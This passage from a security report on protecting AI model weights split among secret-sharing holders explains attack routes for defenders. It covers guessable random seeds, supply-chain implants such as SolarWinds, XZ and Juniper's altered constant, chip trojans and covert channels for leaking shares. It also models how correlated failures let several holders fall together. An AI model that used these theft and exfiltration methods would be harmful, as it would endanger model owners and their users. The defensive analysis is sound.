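| TSSHOCK, shortened proofs | Code | Axelar, ING Bank, ZenGo and Multichain | Restore the full proof |
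| Delayed checks | Protocol | MP-SPDZ, HPMPC and Orq | Use one joint check |

A second implementation won't necessarily help, even against coding mistakes. Taurus's library implemented a newer protocol than tss-lib but joined numbers as ambiguously as tss-lib did. Axelar, ING Bank and ZenGo all shortened the same proof in the same unsafe way. Multichain cut the repetitions in its proof from 128 to 1, which gave a cheater a 50% chance of passing on each try.

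### When the random numbers are predictable

Secret sharing hides a weight only if an attacker can't predict the random numbers used to split it. In the earlier example, the owner split the weight 7 by drawing 3 for A and 9 for B, and then calculating 5 for C.

Suppose the owner's generator starts from a secret digit, the seed, and repeatedly multiplies by 3, keeping only the last digit. A seed of 1 produces 3 and then 9. Although the threshold is three shares, an attacker who has only C's share, 5, and guesses the seed can calculate the other two. The shares add up to 3 + 9 + 5 = 17, whose last digit is the weight, 7.

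An attacker who doesn't know the seed can try all ten. Combined with C's share, the ten seeds give only five possible weights: 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The attacker can then test each seed on the next weight in the file, because the right seed has to give plausible results throughout.

A's share alone would not reveal the weight, because the owner drew it without using the weight. With Shamir's method, however, every share depends on the weight. In the earlier example, the slope was 4 and the share at x = 1 was 0. Anyone who can predict the slope can subtract it from that share and get −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the weight. The other two shares reveal the weight in the same way.

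An attacker can easily rule out wrong seeds because real weights fall in a narrow range. If a weight lies between −1 and 1, multiplying it by 2^16 and rounding gives a whole number between −65,536 and 65,536. With 64-bit shares, a wrong seed would give a result in that range only about once in 140 trillion tries. The attacker would usually need only one or two weights to recognise the right seed.

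The best-known case of a guessable seed began in 2006, when a maintainer of the Linux distribution Debian removed some lines from its copy of OpenSSL, a cryptographic library, because a testing tool had flagged them. Those lines supplied the random number generator with most of its unpredictable data. Without them, the seed depended on little more than the number that Linux gives each running program, which normally had at most 32,768 possible values. Until Debian disclosed the flaw in May 2008, Debian and related systems such as Ubuntu produced keys that an attacker could list in advance. Updating OpenSSL did not make existing keys safe, so users had to replace them.

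If an owner had split weights on such a machine, an attacker with C's share could have tried every seed within seconds. Buying different servers for A, B and C would not have helped, because the flaw was on the owner's machine. Resplitting the weights after the update would not have protected them from someone who had already copied C's old share.

Statistical tests can find some bad random number generators. MP-SPDZ once had a bug that made every 64th random bit zero. Its developers noticed only when the bug caused trouble in setting up machine learning models, though a simple count would have found it. But a good generator with a guessable seed can pass every such test, so a builder should also start the generator 1,000 times and look for repeated output. If there were only 32,768 equally likely seeds, the chance of seeing no repeat would be less than one in a million. Seeing no repeat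 rules out only very small sets of seeds, so someone still has to read the code that chooses the seed.

The owner can reduce the risk further by combining two independent generators. In the toy example, the owner would add a digit from each and keep the last digit of the sum, which is unpredictable if either generator is sound. The generators must not depend on the same processor instruction. The holders need to take the same care when they make Beaver triples or refresh their shares.

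### Who can change the code at every holder

An attacker who can install new code at every holder does not need to find a flaw in the existing code. The owner's release team may be able to do this, and the maintainers of the MPC library and of every library it calls may be able to as well. MP-SPDZ, for example, uses OpenSSL, libsodium and several other libraries. A backdoor like the one planted in the compression library XZ could reach every holder through an update to any of this software.

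Dauterman and colleagues surveyed how organisations set up systems that divide trust. Some involved separate operators, but this took considerable effort. Firefox ran one server for its private usage statistics, and the non-profit ISRG ran the other. Meta initially took months to bring a new advertiser into its two-party system for measuring advertisements. ISRG also found it hard to test software with partners that had different release processes.

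Other systems were easier to run but less independent. Each cryptocurrency custody company in the survey split keys among several secure devices, but it installed and maintained all of those devices itself. Customers could not check that the keys were split. A company could lock itself out of its devices to protect them from a later break-in, but then it could no longer fix bugs.

Dauterman and colleagues propose a system that lets outsiders check what each server is running:

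1. Each server's TEE starts a small, fixed program that accepts updates only with the developer's signature.
2. Before running an update, this program alerts the users and sends them a hash of the new code. It also keeps a log of hashes that nobody can erase.
3. The update runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that prevents it from changing the fixed program or the log.
4. Users compare the hashes from all the servers, and auditors compare them with the published source code.

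In a test of threshold signing on Amazon's servers, this raised the time for one signature share from 10.2 to 15.8 milliseconds. Most of the increase came from the sandbox. The test used no GPU or neural network.

These checks do not stop bugs or backdoors in the published code, as Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors may miss a well-hidden backdoor, and every server will then correctly report that it is running the published code. For very sensitive systems, Dauterman and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving up the ability to send updates.

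Requiring each share holder to approve updates is better than giving up updates altogether, which would be risky. THORChain lost money through flaws that others had already fixed. The key server can withhold a share's decryption key from new code until the holder's own staff have reviewed the source, built the program themselves and approved its hash. No single developer can then change the code everywhere, even if the holders install the update in stages. A log alone might reveal a malicious update only after the weights had been stolen.

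The proposed system must also change if the holders run different programs. Its users expect the same hash from every server, so the owner would need a separate list of approved hashes for each holder.

### A second implementation or formal verification

Dauterman and colleagues name two defences against a bug that all the servers share. The first is to use different implementations, which is called N-version design when they are developed independently from one specification. The second is formal verification, which uses a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to show that a program meets its specification.

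With three holders, the owner needs two different libraries if an attacker must obtain all three shares, and three if any two shares are enough. These libraries must exchange exactly the same messages, and a separate team has to maintain each one.

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of mistakes at every holder at once, including memory overflows and skipped checks. But the holders still share the library, so an error in the specification would affect them all. The delayed checks show how this can happen, because the proofs were about a different version from the one people ran. A useful proof has to cover the protocol with all its shortcuts and connect it to the actual code. It also depends on assumptions about the compiler, the processor and the random numbers, which the owner has to check separately.

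Switching to another protocol has its own risks. THORChain plans to replace GG20, possibly with DKLS, which relies on oblivious transfer. Fordefi's *Devious Transfer* reports flaws in implementations of oblivious transfer that also let attackers extract keys. THORChain is considering vaults that need two signatures made with different cryptography, so that a thief would have to break both. Requiring two signatures has no direct equivalent for a shared model, because holders who calculate together have to follow the same protocol.

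An owner should therefore start by having specialists prove the security of the exact protocol that the holders will run, because extra implementations can't fix a flaw in it. If the threshold is three out of three, the next priority is a second implementation for one holder. If it is two out of three, thoroughly verifying one small program is probably better than maintaining three large ones. That verification should start with the parts that read messages, check for cheating and use random numbers. Reviewers of either design can use mpcsec.org, a guide to common MPC mistakes with examples from real libraries. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* (2026) says the guide also includes instructions for language models that review code.

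## Judging the risk of deliberate supply-chain implants

Nearly all the flaws described so far were mistakes, but an implant is a deliberate change to a product, made to get into its users' machines. An owner can work out which component the share holders have in common, and an attacker who learns the same facts can put an implant in that component.

The maker of an implant can study the checks the product will go through and design the implant to pass them. Some implants respond only to a private key their maker holds, so other attackers can't draw attention to them by using them. The maker can also wait until the implant has reached every holder and then use it at all of them on the same day, an attack against which refreshing the shares gives little protection.

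### Five known implants

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders broke into the system that turns Orion's source code into a finished program and made it add a backdoor. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds signed the altered program without noticing the change and began sending it to customers in March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, but the intruders went on to break further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to a White House count from February 2021.

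A volunteer using the name Jia Tan added the XZ backdoor after spending about two years earning the trust of the project's maintainer. The altered library changed how some Linux servers handled remote logins and let whoever held a particular private key run commands on them. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two altered versions to late February and 9 March 2024. Most of the malicious code was in files disguised as test data. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported on 29 March that another part was only in the release archives, so anyone who read the public source code would have missed it.

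Somebody changed one number in the code of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls. It was Q, one of two constants, P and Q, used by the firewalls' random number generator, Dual EC. The weakness can be shown with ordinary multiplication. Suppose that Q is 3, P is 6 and the generator's secret state is 5. It outputs 5 × 3 = 15, and its next state is 5 × 6 = 30. Anyone who knows that P is twice Q can double the output to get the next state, and then calculate every later output. Dual EC uses points on an elliptic curve instead of ordinary numbers, so nobody can feasibly calculate the ratio from P and Q, but someone who chooses Q can generate it from P using a ratio they already know.

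In 2012, someone replaced Q, a constant in the random number generator of Juniper's firewalls, and could then decrypt the private connections between sites. Juniper had meant to pass the generator's output through a second generator, which would have hidden it, but a bug skipped that step. An owner who combines two generators should therefore test that both contribute to the result.

Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how US National Security Agency (NSA) staff intercepted parcels of network equipment in the post, opened them, installed implants and sent the parcels on to the buyer. In one 2010 case, an implant in equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company made contact with the NSA after several months.

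LiteLLM is a Python package that lets programs call language models from many companies. On 21 October 2026, its own release system built, signed and published a version that stole passwords and keys. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that someone at LiteLLM had put in a public repository in May. The company removed the file containing the key but did not revoke the key itself. In October an intruder used the key to obtain a token with owner's rights over all of LiteLLM's repositories.

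A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to publish more often. The intruder started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. The owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway.

| Case | Component | Who received it | Known exploitation | Time to discovery | Would a different component have helped? |
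|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Network monitoring program | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine US agencies | More than eight months | Yes, against this route |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Compression library | No count; mainly very new Linux versions | None | About five weeks | Yes, and so would an older version |
| Juniper, 2015 | Constant in a firewall's random number generator | No public count | Unknown | More than three years | Yes |
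| NSA interception | Network equipment in transit | No public count | At least one network | Years, and only through a leak | Probably not |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Python package | About 49,000 downloads | Thieves tested stolen logins; no confirmed breach by 26 October | About 80 minutes | Yes, and so would an older version |

### How well ordinary checks work against implants

Using a different product would have kept out four of these five implants, but the attackers might still have got in another way. The acting head of CISA said in January 2021 that about 30 percent of the SolarWinds intruders' known victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. An attacker who wants one particular set of weights will probably try another component if the first attempt fails.

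Using different brands of server does little against interception in the post, because the interceptor picks parcels by their address. Three holders with three brands could each receive an altered machine. Buying through unrelated resellers, not revealing what the machines are for, and collecting them in person helps more. After the leak, Cisco offered to send equipment to addresses unconnected to the customer.

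Signatures did not help in the SolarWinds and LiteLLM cases, because the real maker had signed the altered program. Attackers had already used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. FutureSearch notes that these versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's public repository. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the site that distributes most Python packages, says LiteLLM then adopted a publishing method that lets users detect releases made outside the normal process. In October the intruder got around this check by using the normal process.

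A holder gets better protection by building each program from reviewed source code. This would probably have avoided the October malware, because the intruder had pointed the release system at a different repository. It would not have exposed Juniper's altered constant, which looked as random as the original. A reviewer should ask who chose any unexplained constant in a cryptographic program, and how they chose it. The safest constants come from a published procedure that anyone can repeat.

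Holders can also wait before installing a new version. PyPI suggests a delay of, say, three days, with exceptions for security fixes. That would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, since PyPI blocked the March versions after two and a half hours and the October version after less than two. It would not have avoided the other software implants, which stayed hidden for between five weeks and three years. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations in March automatically took the newest version, which helps explain more than 119,000 downloads in such a short time. Users of the official container image were not affected because it uses a fixed version of each package, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

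A holder that never chose LiteLLM could still have received it through another package. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed the malicious March versions. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Microsoft's finding that the October malware ran whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a 2022 case closer to secure computation, in which test versions of PyTorch, the machine learning library that CrypTen builds on, could pull in a malicious package because it had the same name as a genuine one.

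Such malware can endanger a share without touching it, by stealing administrators' logins. The thief behind the October attack was trying out stolen Amazon logins within about four and a half hours, and the March versions may have exposed logins from more than 2,500 organisations, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. If three holders had installed the package on their administrators' computers, one thief could have stolen the logins for all three.

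Several of these discoveries depended on luck. The security company FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor after looking into a new phone that someone had registered to an employee's account. Freund made his discovery while investigating logins that used too much processor time. The March version of LiteLLM used up a machine's memory, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) recounts. More careful programmers would have avoided the last two clues, so clumsy implants are probably overrepresented among the known cases, and a holder that has noticed nothing odd has learned little about whether it has a well-made one.

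### The disputed report about Supermicro boards

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to Supermicro server boards. The boards had supposedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The alleged chip could interfere with the BMC and, through it, with the whole server. Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed sources.

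Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. In December 2018, Supermicro announced that an outside investigator had tested samples of its boards, including types it had sold to Apple and Amazon, and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its report. In February 2021 it published a longer one with more sources, some of them named, and Supermicro denied that report as well.

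Nobody has publicly produced an altered Supermicro board. This counts against the Supermicro story, because anyone who owned such a board could have photographed it and had it analysed. A small operation that the authorities have kept secret is still possible. A server owner should not count the story as a known case of an implant or choose another brand because of it.

In December 2018 the security researcher Trammell Hudson showed that a hardware implant is feasible by demonstrating a small device that changed a Supermicro BMC's firmware as it passed from the flash chip to the controller. Reading the flash chip with an external device would not reveal such an implant, because the data on the chip stays correct. A holder worried about altered boards should also compare photographs and X-rays of its boards with those of a trusted board.

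### Malicious circuits inside a chip

An attacker could also hide an implant inside the chip. Chips are built largely from logic cells, standard blocks that each carry out one simple operation. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) altered the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. They replaced three cells in one version and two in another with cells that give the opposite output. The circuit that decides whether a program may use protected memory then always allowed it.

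Dorschel and colleagues tested the original layouts by simulation and did not have the altered chips made. Their backdoor would also be easy to notice, because any program that broke the rules would succeed. A group at the University of Michigan had solved both problems in 2016 by manufacturing a processor with a hidden circuit that gave a program full rights only after the program had repeated an unusual operation many times.

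*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the main study of how to find such changes. The researchers used four real chips, with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres and 3.4 million cells in total. One team couldn't alter the finished chips, so it made 40 changes to the design files, which creates the same mismatch between chip and files. The other team ground and etched the chips from the back, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared every cell with the files.

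| Chip | Changes found | Untouched cells wrongly flagged | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough to check by hand. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* quotes Puschner as seeing "cause for cautious optimism" and suggests that better microscopes and clean rooms would help with the 28-nanometre chip.

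Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures with an improved method that missed none of the 40 changes. However, the method could not distinguish five pairs of cells in the 28-nanometre chip's cell library that do different things, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that reverses it. An attacker who knew these pairs could swap one cell for the other without the change showing under the microscope. Sharper images may not solve this problem, although more expensive imaging might tell some of the pairs apart. A chip designer can also leave one cell of each pair out of the design, with almost no downside.

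These results offer share holders little reassurance about current AI chips. The comparison needs the chip's original layout, which Nvidia and its competitors do not give to customers. It can't reveal a change already in the layout, such as one made by an employee or a supplier of circuit designs. It also destroys the chip, so a holder can only inspect other chips from the same batch, which wouldn't reveal whether someone had swapped the one in its server.

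AI chips are also much larger. Photographing just under 1 square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph it at that speed, and its features are much smaller than 28 nanometres. A chip maker with many microscopes could inspect samples, but a share holder could not.

An owner therefore has to trust the chip's designer and factory, or use chips from different ones. Nobody has publicly shown a malicious circuit in a commercial AI chip. Preparing one takes a long time and requires access to design files or a factory, while the October attack on LiteLLM began with a key that anyone could have found online. Most owners should secure their software first, but an owner who expects a government to try to steal the weights can't dismiss the risk of malicious chips.

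### Location checks and remote disabling

Governments may also require chips to have functions that some holders would regard as implants. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a GPU Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but it pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips and claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would allow remote access or control.

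In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters of advanced AI chips to build in a way of verifying the chips' location. Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist, also wanted to stop chips from starting up without an export licence.

A location check can work without satellite navigation. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip needs only a signing key and a network connection.

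Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that any built-in means of control is a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments would try to use. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1993 US encryption chip that gave the government built-in access and that researchers soon found to be flawed. He also rejected comparisons with remote wipe on phones, because that is optional software that the user controls.

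Supporters of location checks reply that a backdoor is secret and gives access to data, while a location check can be public, open to outside review and limited to signing a number. This is a good argument for location checks but a weaker one for remote disabling, because the chip must accept outside commands, and anyone who steals the key for those commands can use it on every chip that accepts it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had itself built optional location software that can indicate which country a chip is in.

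A thief who stole the disabling key could mainly cause an outage. If all three share holders used such GPUs, the thief could stop the service but would not learn the weights. The danger is greater if the same key or connection can also install firmware, since new firmware might read the share. An owner should list the disabling key and the update key as separate components, and ask the chip maker to prove that the disabling key can't change any code. A location check also needs a regular route out of the server, which makes it harder to stop a share from leaking.

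### Moving the shares out

Even with a perfect implant, an attacker must still collect enough shares to reconstruct the weights. For a model with a trillion weights, a share at 64 bits per weight is 8 terabytes. An implant could send that out in about 18 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need 74 days at 10 megabits per second. Answers to users are short text, so a holder can set a low limit on outgoing traffic and investigate anything above it. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025 to protect its own models' weights.

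The messages between holders need a separate rule, because MPC involves far too much data for a low limit. The number and length of these messages normally depend on the model and the length of the input, not on the values of the weights. A gateway can therefore calculate how much data each run should send and block the rest. It can't check the content, because proper MPC messages look random. An attacker with implants at every holder might hide shares in these messages, add the shares together at one site and send out only the weights, which take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. The strictest limit therefore has to apply at every site.

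Limits on how much data can leave a server fail if its share can be regenerated from something short. To save time, an owner might generate A's and B's shares from two random 32-byte seeds and send only the seeds. C's share depends on the weights and has to be sent in full. An attacker then needs 8 terabytes from C but only 32 bytes from each of A and B.

In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025), Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues altered the circuit that prepares Wi-Fi transmissions so that it hid one byte of a model's weights in the opening signal of each transmission. The chip they used was too small to run the model as well, so they supplied the weights from outside. All their test models, which were small, leaked within two hours. At 1,000 transmissions per second, leaking the 56-gigabyte share of a model with 7 billion weights would take almost two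 years, while leaking a seed would take only 32 transmissions.

The owner should therefore send every holder its full share and delete the seeds. The holders should treat the seeds for Beaver triples just as carefully, because those seeds can also expose the weights. The key that decrypts a share on disk is also short. If a thief has already copied the encrypted file, perhaps from a backup, an implant only has to send the key.

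Some implants send no data to the attacker. Whoever altered Juniper's constant only had to record encrypted traffic in transit to be able to read it. If an owner had sent all three shares through such a firewall, that attacker could have read them by eavesdropping on the owner's internet connection, without attacking any holder. The owner should encrypt each share before it reaches the firewall, using software with a different random number generator.

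| Control | What it makes harder | What can still get out |
|---|---|---|
| A low limit on outgoing data, on a gateway from a different maker than the servers | Copying a full share | Seeds and keys |
| Connections only to the owner and the other holders | Contact with the implant's maker | Data hidden in permitted messages |
| No lookups of outside internet addresses, which the SolarWinds implant used to make contact | Sending a seed or key inside a lookup | Data hidden in permitted messages |
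| A management network with no route to the internet | Sending data through the BMC | Data that a visitor collects on site |
| Full shares, with the seeds deleted | Replacing a large theft with a tiny one | Keys to encrypted copies |
| No wireless parts, and drives that never leave the site intact | Theft by radio or by hand | Data that leaves over the network |

The last row needs as much attention as the network. An 8-terabyte share fits on a single drive, and a technician who pretends that drive is faulty can replace it and carry the original out in a pocket. The holder should encrypt every drive, keep the key on another machine and destroy old drives on site in front of two people.

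## Estimating the chance that enough share holders fall together

An owner who has listed and checked the components still has to judge how likely an attacker is to get a threshold number of shares. Multiplying the holders' separate risks gives the right answer only if the compromises are independent. Shared components may make them dependent, but separately developed components can also fail together. The best evidence comes from software engineers, who have studied since the 1980s how often separately written programs fail on the same input.

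### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Some aircraft, railways and nuclear plants use N-version design so that a mistake in one version of a program does not cause an accident. Earlier calculations of how much this improves safety assumed that the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

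Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification without discussing it with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming*.

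Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases when testing for it.

Using three programs and taking a majority vote still helped on average, with failures on about 0.004 percent of inputs, compared with 0.07 percent for the average single program. Similarly, a two-out-of-three threshold fails when two of the three share holders are compromised. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An owner's particular group of holders may likewise be much less reliable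 than the average group.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version design, criticised the experiment for years, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

| The critics' objection | Knight and Leveson's reply |
|---|---|
| The programmers followed no strict method, and 200 acceptance tests were too few. | The programmers had already tested their own work, and the finished programs rarely failed. |
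| The programmers were students. | UCLA used students too. One participant with over ten years' experience had faults whose failures coincided with those of a student with no professional experience. |
| The task was too small to allow different designs. Its specification had 6 pages, compared with 64 in a UCLA experiment. | The longer specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left less room for different designs. |
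| The UCLA experiment found only one identical pair among 82 faults that it removed before acceptance. | Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and UCLA did not test how often that happened. |

The last reply matters most because a voting system fails whenever most of its versions fail together, whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson also cite a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to UCLA's and included one of the critics among its researchers. That experiment also found that failures were not independent. The critics were right that one small task can't settle how useful N-version design is in general, but Knight and Leveson had not claimed that it could.

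*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) gives a better reason to doubt that the tenfold excess is typical. The missile task often combines several conditions with "or", so when one condition is true, a mistake in another has no effect. Unrelated mistakes in two programs can therefore stay hidden on most inputs and show up on the same few. Bishop suggests that the missile task could be close to a worst case for this effect. But in the NASA experiment, where this effect had little chance to occur, the average group of three still failed only four times less often than a single program. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter procedures, the factor was about 13.

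Hidden faults can also make share holders fall together, even when the faults are unrelated. Suppose two holders have different flaws in their BMCs but use the same remote-access product to keep outsiders off their management networks. The flaws do no harm until someone breaks that product, which lets an attacker reach both BMCs.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the coinciding failures back to the code. Some programmers made equivalent mistakes because parts of the problem were harder than others. Other mistakes looked different but caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the program. The researchers concluded that minor changes in how the teams worked would not have helped much.

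Different hardware and firmware developers also make the same mistakes. For example, three BMC codebases failed to enforce the same message check, and TEE.fail defeated the memory encryption on both Intel and AMD processors.

### Why separate development does not give independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this mathematically. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. This is the input's difficulty. The result follows in three steps:

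1. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their versions fail on a particular input x is θ(x) × θ(x).
2. For an input that arrives at random, the chance that both fail is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs.
3. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So the average of θ² equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty.

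This gives the formula:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. If one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too. This can happen even if the teams did not copy from each other or use the same tools.

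The effect can be large even for reliable programs. Eckhardt and Lee give an example with assumed difficulties in which the average version fails on 0.02 percent of inputs. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed difficulties it takes 17 versions.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that this kind of reasoning also applies to security. For share holders, x can stand for an attack technique and θ(x) for the chance that it works on a randomly chosen stack, where a stack is everything a holder runs, from the chips to the MPC program. Suppose one of ten techniques works on half of all stacks and the other nine never work. An attacker who picks a technique at random then has a 0.05 chance of breaking into any one holder.

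| Calculation | Two holders | Three holders |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the separate risks | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.05³ = 0.000125 |
| Random technique, used on every holder | 0.5² ÷ 10 = 0.025 | 0.5³ ÷ 10 = 0.0125 |
| Best technique, used on every holder | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5³ = 0.125 |

For two holders, the formula gives 0.0025 plus a variance of 0.0225, which equals the 0.025 in the middle row. Assuming independence therefore understates the chance of theft by a factor of ten with two holders and a hundred with three.

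The bottom row is more realistic for theft, because an attacker can study the techniques and choose the best one, whereas the inputs to a flight computer aren't chosen to make it fail. Even this row assumes that the holders chose their stacks separately. If they all run the same stack, the best technique works on either all of them or none, so the chance is 0.5 however many holders there are.

### When different methods help

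Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the difficulty depend on the development method, so that θ_A applies to method A and θ_B to method B:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than it would if their failures were independent.

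Bishop describes an experiment with software for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Certain faults in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and faults in a similar function of another program could only produce a wrong 0. Since the correct answer was the same for both programs, these faults could never make both wrong at once.

Negative covariance protects less against an attacker than against random inputs, because an attacker can choose a different technique for each holder. In a modified version of the earlier example, technique 1 works on half of the stacks like A's and never on those like B's, while technique 2 does the reverse. An attacker who must use the same technique on both holders can never get both shares. The formula therefore gives zero, the sum of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and a covariance of −0.0025. But a real attacker can use technique 1 on A and technique 2 on B, and succeeds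 with a chance of 0.25, as before. The different stacks still help, because the attacker now has to find and prepare two techniques instead of one.

Whether variety helps also depends on the threshold. Littlewood and Miller prove that if a system fails only when all its versions fail, using different methods lowers the chance of failure, provided the methods are otherwise equally good. This corresponds to a scheme in which every share is needed to rebuild the weights. They found no such simple rule for systems that fail when two out of three versions fail. Littlewood and colleagues add that three different methods can do worse in such a system than one method used three times. An owner with a two-out-of-three threshold therefore can't assume that more variety always helps.

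Neither formula lets an owner calculate the risk of a particular arrangement. To measure θ for one technique, the owner would need many separately developed stacks to try it on. Littlewood and colleagues also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess backup equipment in nuclear plants often use a simpler method, the beta-factor model. It divides each unit's failures into those that affect only that unit and those with a common cause, which affect all units at once. β is the fraction with a common cause.

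Suppose each holder has a chance q = 0.05 of being compromised in a given year, β is 0.1, and an attacker needs all three shares:

- A common cause opens all three holders with a chance of 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.
- Separate compromises each have a chance of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so all three happen with a chance of 0.045³, or about 0.00009.

The total is about 0.0051, or roughly 1 in 200. Multiplying the three risks as if they were independent gives 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. Almost all of the total comes from the common cause, although that cause accounts for only a tenth of the compromises at each holder.

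| β | All three shares needed | All five shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 0.00003% |
| 0.01 | 0.062% | 0.050% |
| 0.1 | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

Going from three holders to five makes theft 400 times less likely if β is zero, but hardly changes the risk if β is 0.1. The risk can never fall below β × q, so beyond a few holders the owner can lower it much further only by reducing β or q.

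With a threshold of two out of three, a β of 0.1 matters less. The risk rises only from 0.73 percent to about 1.1 percent, because two separate compromises were already fairly likely. This is still about twice the risk of requiring all three shares.

The model leaves out common causes that affect only some of the holders, such as a GPU flaw that opens A and B but not C. If the inventory contains such a flaw, it is better to use the cut sets, with an estimated chance for each component. A value of β borrowed from engineering may also be too low, because it describes accidental failures of equipment such as pumps and generators, while a thief who wants all the shares will look for weaknesses that the holders have in common. The β for that thief could be much higher than for an ordinary criminal who happens to break into one holder.

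### How often three stacks are open at once

Attackers can use a flaw only during its exposure window, which runs from the time an attacker can use the flaw until the affected holder has repaired it. Let λ be the number of new flaws a year that would let an attacker read a holder's share, and w the length of each window in years. A stack is open at a given moment if at least one such flaw became usable during the preceding period of length w. On average λw flaws did, and if they appear at random times, the chance that there were none is exp(−λw). The stack is therefore open for this fraction of the time:

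1 − exp(−λw)

If three stacks have unrelated flaws, the fraction of the time during which all three are open is this number cubed.

| Flaws per stack per year | Days to repair | One stack open | All three open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 30 | 56% | 18% |
| 10 | 3 | 7.9% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 365 | 63% | 25% |

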